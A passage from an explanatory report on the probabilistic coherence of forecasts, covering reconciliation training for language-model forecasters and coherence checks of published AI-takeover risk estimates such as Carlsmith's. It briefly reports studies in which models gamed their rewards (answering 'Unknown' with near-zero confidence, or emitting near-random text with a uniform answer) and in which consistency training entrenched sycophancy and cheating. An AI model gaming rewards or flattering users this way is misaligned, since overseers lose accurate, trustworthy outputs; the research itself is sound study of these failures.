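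Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random for each question during training, or having a second model look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Both would make it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only a few checks. An argument map's author can game the checks more easily than a model in training, because she can see all the links and adjust her numbers before anybody tests them. Asking her for a few related credences that aren't on the map would be a simple way to make this harder.

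## Reconciling the reasons behind the numbers, and training for coherence

Projection treats the election forecaster's 0.40 and 0.50 as equally doubtful because it uses only the numbers. A language model usually also writes down its reasons, and these can show which number deserves more trust. Perhaps it based the 0.40 for a win by at least 1% on the candidate's party, and the 0.50 for a win by at least 5% on the latest polls. If it considered the party and the polls together, it might well raise the 0.40 and keep the 0.50. *Reconciliation* means revising conflicting credences after comparing the evidence and reasoning given for each. Yuan and colleagues built a system that does this automatically.

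### How the system works

The system takes one forecasting question at a time and goes through four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the question's negation, a chain of increasingly general events and, for some questions, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. A typical group has about seven questions, including the original.
2. A language-model judge discards any relation that looks wrong.
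3. GPT-5.1 searches the news and answers each question separately. It returns a probability, a brief explanation, up to five reasons on each side and up to five main uncertainties.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, estimates and reasons in the group and predicts whether one of the events will happen. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes the new forecast. It then does the same for the other events.

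A wrongly generated relation can make a sound forecaster look incoherent, so Yuan and colleagues audited the relations. The judge had approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, 1,562 of 1,587 chains and 369 of 404 sets of alternatives. Yuan and colleagues read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no errors. This puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate for each kind at 5.8%. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the limit to 2%, but assumes that the three kinds are equally common. Sets of alternatives make up only about a tenth of the approved groups, and the judge rejected them most often, so 5.8% is the safer limit for them.

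### The three parts of the loss

Training adjusts the smaller model to reduce a number called the *loss*. Here the loss has three parts with almost equal weights:

- **Accuracy** (0.33) is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes are known.
- **Consistency** (0.33) penalises broken relations. For a negation or a set of alternatives, the penalty is the square of the gap between the total and 1. For a chain, it is the average amount by which an event's probability exceeds that of the next, more general event, multiplied by five.
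- **Closeness** (0.34) is the mean squared difference between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's, over every question in the group.

For example, suppose the training data included a past question about a treaty, and GPT-5.1 had given a probability of 0.60 to the treaty and 0.55 to its negation. The table shows the loss for four possible answers from the smaller model.

| New forecasts (treaty, no treaty) | Loss if there was a treaty | Loss if there was none |
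|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone: 0.60, 0.55 | 0.060 | 0.126 |
| Project: 0.525, 0.475 | 0.076 | 0.093 |
| Trust the 0.60: 0.60, 0.40 | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Trust the 0.55: 0.45, 0.55 | 0.104 | 0.071 |

In both cases, the best answer is coherent and keeps the estimate that leaned toward the actual outcome. Projection is never the best or the worst answer. The model has no access to the outcome when it answers, so it can only do better than projection over many questions by learning what kind of reasoning tends to accompany the better estimate.

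### Consistency with and without the reasons

All the training questions had resolved before March 2026, and the test questions came from May to July. The reconciled forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, compared with 0.152 for GPT-5.1's original forecasts, an improvement of 9.3%. The improvement was larger on questions from prediction markets (11%) than on questions generated from sources such as economic statistics and share prices (8%).

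Violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the relation. For an event and its negation, the typical gap between the summed probabilities and 100% fell from about 22 percentage points to 7, and for sets of alternatives it fell from 47 to 15. Reconciliation also improved the Brier score on negated questions by 20%, to 0.141, nearly as good as the score on the original questions.

Yuan and colleagues compared the system with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one ingredient. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

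| Method | Brier score | Violations for negations and alternatives | Violations for chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained without the consistency part of the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained on ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
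| Untrained GPT-5.1, shown the constraints but not the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 answers | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

Like projection, untrained GPT-5.1 removed every violation when given the constraints without the reasons behind the estimates, but it made the forecasts 4.0% less accurate. GPT-5.1 was instructed to use its judgment about the events and not to change numbers merely to make them consistent. But it saw only the questions, the constraints and the first estimates, not the search results, so it may have replaced informed estimates with guesses. A capable model can apparently leave forecasts less accurate than a simple formula would if it has to make them consistent without seeing the evidence for them.

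The best evidence that the reasons matter comes from the version trained without them. It became almost as consistent as the full system, but its accuracy improved by only 2.7%, about the same as with projection. This also weakens the explanation that the full system succeeded only by learning from outcomes that GPT-5.1 is generally too confident and correcting for that, since the version without reasons could have learned the same correction.

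Other rows suggest that the consistency penalty did little for accuracy. The improvement was 9.7% without the penalty, and 8.9% with ten answers to one question in place of related questions. Chance could explain the difference between either figure and 9.3%. As Yuan and colleagues conclude, the related questions and the consistency penalty are needed to make the forecasts agree, but most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from learning to weigh reasons. Even a plain average of ten answers, with no training, improved accuracy by 6.6%, and chance could explain that difference from 9.3% too.

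The reasons in this experiment also include facts that GPT-5.1 found in its searches, so some of the benefit may come from pooling more evidence rather than from comparing arguments. That would matter for AI risk, where every forecaster has access to the same few facts and arguments.

A human author can reconcile an argument map in a similar way. The author who gave 0.50 for T, 0.40 for K given T and 0.30 for K had four possible repairs, and the numbers alone gave her no reason to prefer one. Suppose she gave T only 0.50 because she expected chip shortages to slow progress, but assumed uninterrupted progress when she gave K 0.30. The conflict then comes from her inconsistent assumptions about chips. Once she settles on one assumption, she has a reason for choosing a repair, and readers can dispute that reason.

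### What the system leaves out

The system handles negations, sets of alternatives and chains, but not conditional credences. It therefore can't check credences against the product rule or the law of total probability, which most links in an argument map depend on. It also needs the relations as input, so it can't determine whether an essay's author meant "supports" or "entails". Cost and running time kept Yuan and colleagues from trying large groups of questions, and a group of seven is much smaller than AMTAIR's 23-statement map of Carlsmith's argument.

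The need for outcomes is a more serious obstacle. The smaller model learned to weigh reasons by training on questions that resolved within about a year. It might have learned, for example, to give recent polls more weight than general remarks about a party, which doesn't help in judging an argument about AI takeover. Without outcomes for questions like that, nobody can train the model on them or test whether what it learned carries over.

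### Penalising Dutch books

A developer could also train the forecaster to be coherent, instead of correcting its answers afterwards. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit against the model's answers as a penalty during training. A program would generate events with known logical relations, such as rain tomorrow in Boston but not in New York, and the model would estimate the probability of each.

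This doesn't require knowing outcomes, so the events could be as far off as 2070. The penalty is also stricter than a list of separate checks. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that the penalty also covers disagreements between paraphrases, and using a second model to look for problems on which the first does badly. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program gives an exact reward for a whole set of answers, which may make training less noisy than using a reward estimated by another model. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) goes further and treats bounded Dutch books as a way to define understanding as well as to train for it.

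The penalty has the same main weakness as projection. For the treaty forecaster's 0.60 and 0.55, the penalty is 0.075, and lowering either number by 0.01 reduces it by 0.005. Training on the penalty alone would therefore push both numbers down equally, even if the 0.60 was right. In the form Andrews gives, the penalty also covers only unconditional credences, so a developer who wanted to train a model on argument maps would have to add the bets that are called off when a condition is false.

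Andrews has not trained a model with the penalty, but a narrower experiment suggests that training for coherence need not reduce accuracy. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Those answers contained no new evidence, so the model's probabilities should have stayed the same on average, but they drifted for about the first five answers before settling. Fine-tuning with a penalty for this drift substantially reduced it without making the answers less accurate.

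Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend consistency training for a much wider range of behaviour, such as giving the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses. They warn that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with unhelpful answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest combining the measure with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or keeping the model close to its earlier version. The accuracy and closeness parts of the loss used by Yuan and colleagues serve a similar purpose.

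### Training on outcomes alone

Correct probabilities are always coherent, so training for accuracy might improve coherence without any penalty for incoherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. For each question, it had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right. The training data also included 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged probabilities, but not consistency.

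They then ran the ten checks on the questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average violation, on the logarithmic measure, for seven of the checks and for all ten together.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
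| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

By the frequentist measure, the overall improvement was only 4%. (The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%, but these don't match the totals in its appendix.) Training on outcomes therefore helped only a little, and it made the model less coherent on the simplest relation, the one between an event and its negation. One possible reason is that the model's first guess at an open-ended question is usually wrong, so it learned to give low probabilities. If it carried this habit over to yes-or-no questions, it would assign too low a probability to both an event and its negation.

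The version of the reconciliation system trained without a consistency penalty improved more, with 52% fewer violations for negations and alternatives. But it received all the related questions together, whereas Qwen3-8B answered them one at a time.

Developers who want to train on outcomes for long-range questions could use related questions that resolve sooner. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this as an additional reward. For example, a model predicting who will win an election would also predict who will lead the polls in October. An AI risk question could be paired with one about whether the next generation of models will pass its developers' alignment tests, though a good record on such questions would be only indirect evidence about a catastrophe.

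Even rewards based on outcomes can have bad side effects. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time, since a wrong answer given with zero confidence is not penalized. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

### Becoming coherent about the wrong picture

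A coherence penalty allows even more such tricks. The full Dutch-book penalty rules out answering 50% to everything, but a model could divide the future into four cases, give each one 25%, and work out every other answer by counting cases. If catastrophe were one of the four, the model would give it a 25% chance whatever the evidence and still incur no penalty.

Experiments in mathematics show how this kind of training can go wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model solve each problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched its most common one. At first, this worked about as well as training with the correct answers. On one set of problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which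 still earned the reward because its answers agreed with each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures in most of its tests. Rewarding models for agreeing with their own majority answer improved only those specialised in mathematics, and rewarding confidence made performance collapse in every setting.

A developer could detect these extreme failures by testing the model on questions with known answers, and stop training in time, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend. A mistaken assumption that the model applies consistently would be much harder to notice. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced cheating on tasks, and the best methods did so in 80% of runs. But it usually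 increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to suppress intermittent faults and strengthen stable ones. But in their further tests, fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without selecting for agreement, explained much of the reduction in intermittent faults. Their methods also reward similar answers rather than answers that obey the probability axioms. Still, the idea fits forecasting well. If a model assumes in every session that governments will stop dangerous AI projects, its answers won't conflict on that point, so a coherence penalty won't correct the assumption.

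A good score on a coherence check is some evidence of knowledge if the model wasn't trained for coherence, but a model that was may have learned to make its answers agree without knowing more. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, agreement was a useful sign of correctness at first but became almost uninformative as training went on.

An auditor could keep some checks, such as Cond, out of the training and use only those for testing. This is difficult with the Dutch-book penalty, which covers every constraint among the events at once. She could still test the model on unfamiliar topics and wordings, in separate sessions. Passing would show that the model had learned to be coherent in general, which is useful, but not that it knew more about AI. Failing would prove that some of its credences were wrong, however the developer trained it.

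There is still a good case for training models to be coherent, because a coherent model's assumptions about AI risk are easier to find and dispute. When a model's answers conflict, a critic first has to work out which of them to challenge. Andrews similarly suggests that once a model passes the coherence checks, researchers could study which probability distributions would explain its answers. But a developer who publishes AI risk estimates from a model trained for coherence should disclose this training and report whether it changed the model's accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

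## Checking published estimates of AI risk

Most people who publish an estimate of AI risk give a single number, which can't be checked for coherence. Carlsmith gave a credence for every step of his argument, and a dozen reviewers and 21 professional forecasters then did the same.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

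| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
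| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The six credences multiply to 0.0514, which matches Carlsmith's figure of about 5%. Like any chain given without additional probabilities, they can't fail a coherence check. The first false premise is premise 1 with probability 0.350, and premises 2 to 6 with probabilities 0.130, 0.312, 0.073, 0.081 and 0.003. Together with the 0.051 probability that all six are true, these add up to 1.

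Carlsmith also has an appendix that restates the argument with three premises and includes some probabilities that the chain doesn't need. He gives 0.65 to premise 1, 0.35 to premise 3 given only premise 1, and 0.20 to an existential catastrophe given both. The 0.35 differs from the 0.40 in the table because it includes futures without strong incentives. By the law of total probability, 0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x, where x is the probability of premise 3 if premise 1 is true but incentives are weak. His numbers therefore imply that x is 0.15, which fits his explanation that misaligned systems are less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives.

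The 0.20 is slightly inconsistent with the longer version of the argument. If all six premises of that version are true, the three in the shorter version are true as well, so the shorter version can't be less probable. But 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455, which is about 0.6 percentage points too low. All of Carlsmith's credences are multiples of 5%, so rounding can explain the gap, and changing the 0.20 to 0.23 would remove it.

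In the appendix, Carlsmith also lists the reasons why there might be no catastrophe, and his credences in them are exactly 1 minus the originals. This is weak evidence of coherence, because he writes that he tried to make his numbers consistent and had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A language model that answers related questions in one conversation can similarly make its answers fit its earlier ones.

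In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new credences for the premises, so anyone who quotes the new total with the old credences creates a conflict that may not exist in Carlsmith's own beliefs. Fairly small changes would remove it. Raising each of the first five credences by about a seventh, for example from 0.65 to 0.74 and from 0.40 to 0.46, almost doubles the product to 10%.

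### A reader who accepts the premises and says 15%

Suppose a reader accepts all six of the original numbers but puts the risk at 15%. If by "risk" she means the probability that all six premises are true, her estimates are incoherent, because the product rule gives 5.1%.

If she means an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by any route, her numbers are coherent. Carlsmith agrees that other routes exist. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or less advanced systems might seek power. He therefore calls his product a lower bound, but would add only a percentage point or two for these cases. She has to add 9.9 percentage points (0.15 − 0.051 = 0.099), so about two thirds of her total risk comes from futures in which at least one premise is false.

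In most stories about AI systems disempowering humanity, the systems cause over $1 trillion of damage in the process, so premises 4 to 6 are true in nearly all the catastrophes she has in mind. If she also believes that only APS systems could cause such a catastrophe, premise 1 is true as well. The extra 0.099 must then come from futures in which the first false premise is 2 or 3, which have a total probability of 0.130 + 0.312 = 0.442.

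A catastrophe would therefore have to happen in about 22% of those futures, compared with about 25% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) by her numbers when the first three premises are all true. She is implying that weak incentives or easier alignment would hardly reduce the risk. This is coherent but odd for someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument, and she might change one of her numbers once she noticed it.

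### Reviewers who gave both kinds of estimate

Carlsmith published the reviewers' credences and comments in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The questionnaire the reviewers answered, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also asked for an overall probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". A reviewer who answered that question as written couldn't include other routes to catastrophe in the overall probability.

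Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a number for every premise. The products in the table are new calculations from those numbers.

| Reviewer | Premises 1 to 6 (%) | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 43.5% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30.0% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% |
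| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Only Kokotajlo's numbers are far apart. He may have been answering a broader question, since the published summary describes the last column only as the probability of doom by 2070. But he also said in the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his real view was more pessimistic than the product of his six numbers. He blamed the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look too improbable.

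That may be a good reason to distrust the product, but the two estimates are still incompatible. If Kokotajlo thinks there is a 65% chance that all six premises are true, at least one of his six credences is too low. If he kept 77% for the first premise, the other five would have to average about 97%.

The other eight pairs match closely, but this isn't very good evidence of coherence. Asked for his overall probability in the questionnaire, Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%. He had multiplied his credences, so the two figures had to match. In the later discussion, he wrote that he was surprised by how small the result was and would have predicted something closer to 2%, about five times the product. The table doesn't show this gap. Several other reviewers probably multiplied too, since their totals match the products to the last digit they reported.

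Lifland avoided the ambiguity by giving two totals, 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. The two are compatible because the higher figure covers more cases. He also complains in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report's breakdown of the risk may push estimates down.

We can check even incomplete answers. Wallace gave no credence for premise 6, but his credences for the first five multiply to 1.7%, so his credence in all six can't coherently be higher. His overall estimate was 2%, which passes only if we allow for rounding.

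### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, people with very good records on short-term questions. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Seventeen of the forecasters gave a single number for each premise and for the overall probability. For thirteen of them, the overall probability was within about 0.1 percentage points of the product of their premise probabilities. The table shows the other four.

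| Superforecaster | Premises 1 to 6 (%) | Product | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16.0% | 12% |

Each row comes from one person, so these gaps could be real faults in individual forecasts. The first three people might have included other routes to catastrophe in their totals. AI expert 4's last three credences might not have been conditional, in which case the software shouldn't have multiplied them. Someone who thinks there is a 7% chance of $1 trillion in damage and a 5% chance of disempowerment, without assuming the earlier premises are true, could reasonably give 5% to the whole scenario.

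Both explanations are weaker for non-expert 6. Other routes can only add to the risk, so they can't explain a total below the product. This is the clearest inconsistency in either set of reviews, although the gap of four percentage points is smaller than Kokotajlo's.

The group results are also inconsistent, as Carlsmith points out. The final medians for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall estimate was 1%. The forecasters' first answers, which they gave before discussing the questions with each other, had the opposite problem. Those medians multiply to about 0.9%, but the median overall estimate was only 0.3%. (Some other superforecasters joined between the two rounds, so the groups weren't identical.)

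### How coherent people make an incoherent group

A group's average estimates can be inconsistent with each other even if every member's estimates are coherent. Suppose two people estimate the probability of a premise A and of a second premise B given A. A pessimist gives 0.9 to each, so his probability that both are true is 0.81. An optimist gives 0.1 to each, so her probability that both are true is 0.01. Both people are coherent, and the average of their probabilities that both premises are true is 0.41. But their average estimate for each premise is 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25.

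The difference of 0.16 is the covariance of the two credences, which measures how much people who give high numbers for one premise also tend to give high numbers for the other. If one person had given 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, both products would have been 0.09, and the product of the averages, still 0.25, would have been too high.

This makes a large difference for the nine reviewers in the first table. The average of their products is 11.2%, but the product of their average credences, calculated from the same 54 numbers, is 5.6%. Two people quoting "the reviewers' average" could therefore report risks that differ by a factor of two without either making an arithmetical error.

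We can combine people's coherent credences into coherent group credences by averaging their probabilities for complete outcomes and calculating conditional credences from those averages. In the example with two people, the group gives 0.5 to A and 0.41 to A and B together, so its credence in B given A is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. This is much closer to the pessimist's 0.9 than to the optimist's 0.1 because the pessimist thought A was nine times as likely, which gives the pessimist's credence in B given A nine times the weight.

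Medians have no equally simple formula. The median for each premise can come from a different person, and discussion can change which person it is. But medians can still reveal incoherence when one event entails another. If everyone in a group gives the narrower event no more probability than the broader one, the group's median for the narrower event can't be higher either. So if the same people answer both questions and the median for the narrower event is higher, at least one of them was incoherent.

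### Surveys with inconsistent answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which experts and superforecasters estimated many risks. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so extinction should be less likely than catastrophe. The medians of both groups pass this check, but individual members could still have failed it.

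In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Another version of the question asked for the probability that this will happen because humans are unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome. A larger survey in 2023 produced the same two medians.

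Different randomly chosen researchers answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Some researchers would probably have given a higher number if they had been asked the narrower question instead of the broader one. Mentioning loss of control may bring to mind a particular way for things to go wrong, which makes the outcome seem more probable. Two coherent groups could also have given these answers if the group asked the narrower question happened to include more pessimists, but random assignment makes a large difference between the groups unlikely, and the result appeared twice.

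The 2023 survey also asked about two kinds of automation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but the forecasts put them 69 years apart.

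Again, separate groups gave the two answers. The wording leaves some room for both answers to be right, because a researcher might think that being a judge or a priest involves more than a list of tasks. The group asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for several jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Neither difference seems large enough to justify a gap of 69 years.

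The choice between percentages and odds can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was a few per cent. Another group gave odds as "1 in X" after seeing examples of other rare events, and its median was below one in a million. This suggests that many people have no settled number in mind, though it doesn't show that any one person was incoherent either. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because it is near the bottom of the scale, but choose a far smaller number when the examples make one in a million seem normal.

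If one person gave both answers, the usual measures would understate the conflict, as they do for other very small risks. The arbitrage profit would be only 0.01, even though 2% is 20,000 times one in a million.

### Language models' own estimates

Nobody seems to have published a coherence test of language models' own estimates of AI risk. The automated checks described earlier included questions about AI laws and policies, but not about extinction or loss of control. AMTAIR's inconsistent figures for Carlsmith's argument came from a model reading someone else's report, so they don't show what the model itself would estimate.

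Such a test would be easy to run. The two AI Impacts questions about extinction already form a Consequence check, and an experimenter can put both to the same model in separate sessions. A survey can't do this with people, who remember what they said. The experimenter could then ask for the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises in a new session, along with the probabilities that all six are true and that catastrophe happens by any route. The instructions would have to say which premises to assume, or the model might make the mistake that AI expert 4 may have made. Asking for some answers as percentages and others as odds would also show whether the format affects models' answers as much as it affects people's.

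### Whether the numbers have any basis

Some critics think published estimates of AI risk are too poorly founded to be worth checking. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions shows much skill at estimating very rare events. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

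The surveys support part of this objection. If the format of a question can change the typical answer by a factor of more than ten thousand, a government shouldn't rely on that answer. Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision for his estimate. He reports that his result ranges from about 0.1% with optimistic inputs to 40% with pessimistic ones, and that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

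Carlsmith defends using numbers on the grounds that they communicate his view better than phrases like "significant risk" and help people find out where they disagree. For example, he and Aschenbrenner, one of his reviewers, gave identical credences to premises 2, 3 and 4, so their tenfold disagreement comes entirely from the other three. Aschenbrenner thought it less likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, that serious damage would lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

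Carlsmith also argues that people's actions amount to bets about the future even if they never write down a forecast. The lack of past cases makes both 10% and 0.00002% hard to defend, and a government that ignores the risk is also relying on judgement. This is a good reply to anyone who treats "no reliable estimate" as "no risk". It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation, because a government can choose policies that work for many estimates without settling on one.

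The objection is also weaker for individual premises than for the whole argument. Open Philanthropy's questionnaire explains that someone with a credence below 10% in an event would rather win a prize for rolling one particular number on a ten-sided die than win the same prize if the event happens. That definition makes sense for the feasibility of APS systems but not for extinction, because nobody could collect the prize. Different premises also have different kinds of evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines separate claims that roughly match Carlsmith's premises, including whether AI systems will know if they are in training or in use. Its claims are worded differently from his premises, so a credence in one of its claims can't simply replace a credence in the matching premise.

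Forecasters can also connect their long-range estimates to questions that will resolve sooner. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that a group concerned about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants looked for earlier events that would change their minds. For example, the concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without developing a particular set of dangerous capabilities.

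Suppose a member of that group gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance that those capabilities appear by a certain date, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if they do. By the law of total probability, she must give a 10% chance of catastrophe if they don't. Any other answer, such as 18%, would make her estimates inconsistent. Answering 10% commits her to halving her overall estimate if the date passes without those capabilities. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger proposes tracking forecasts of existential risk over time, as economists have done with inflation forecasts since the 1960s. Critics could use such records to check whether forecasters changed their estimates as they had said they would.

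## How splitting an argument into steps changes the estimate

Suppose a conclusion depends on five steps all being true, and an author gives each one a credence of 0.8 assuming the earlier steps are true. The probability that all five are true is 0.33. If she divides the same argument into ten steps and again gives each one 0.8, the probability falls to 0.11, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. Both chains pass every coherence check, because any conditional probabilities between 0 and 1 in such a chain are consistent with some joint distribution.

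She would have to give each of ten steps about 0.89 to get 0.33. More generally, someone who splits a step in two has to give each half a higher credence than the whole to keep the estimate the same. If people don't raise their credences enough, an author can lower an estimate just by adding steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% for all six. After Trump got through the first four, his chance of winning was 74% according to prediction markets, but only 25% according to Silver's numbers for the last two stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to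 make three mistakes.

One mistake in multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is to estimate each without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 25% chance that he is strong, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 75% chance that he is weak, with a 35% chance of passing each. Before the race starts, his chance of passing any one stage is 50%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises to 64% at the second and 94% at the sixth. His chance of passing all six is about 18.5%, nearly twelve times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances.

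A coherence check can't detect this mistake. A forecaster who gives each of the six stages a 50% chance, both on its own and given that the earlier stages succeeded, is treating them as independent coin tosses. Her probabilities are coherent, even though they rest on a false belief about elections. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities struggle to adjust their estimates enough when they imagine a surprising success instead of seeing it happen.

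The second mistake is avoiding extreme numbers. The market's 74% for Trump's last two stages required something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky points out that such numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Small errors compound, so if ten steps should each get 95% but are given 90%, multiplying them gives about 35% instead of 60%. The third mistake is overlooking other routes to the same outcome and so treating a step as necessary when it isn't.

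The product rule is always true, and none of this is an objection to it. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that the method can be misused, but replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much likelier than the others. He also wants to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that the tournament's best forecasters used the method all the time.

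### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares made this criticism of Carlsmith's six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares argues that if an author tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the final estimate will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

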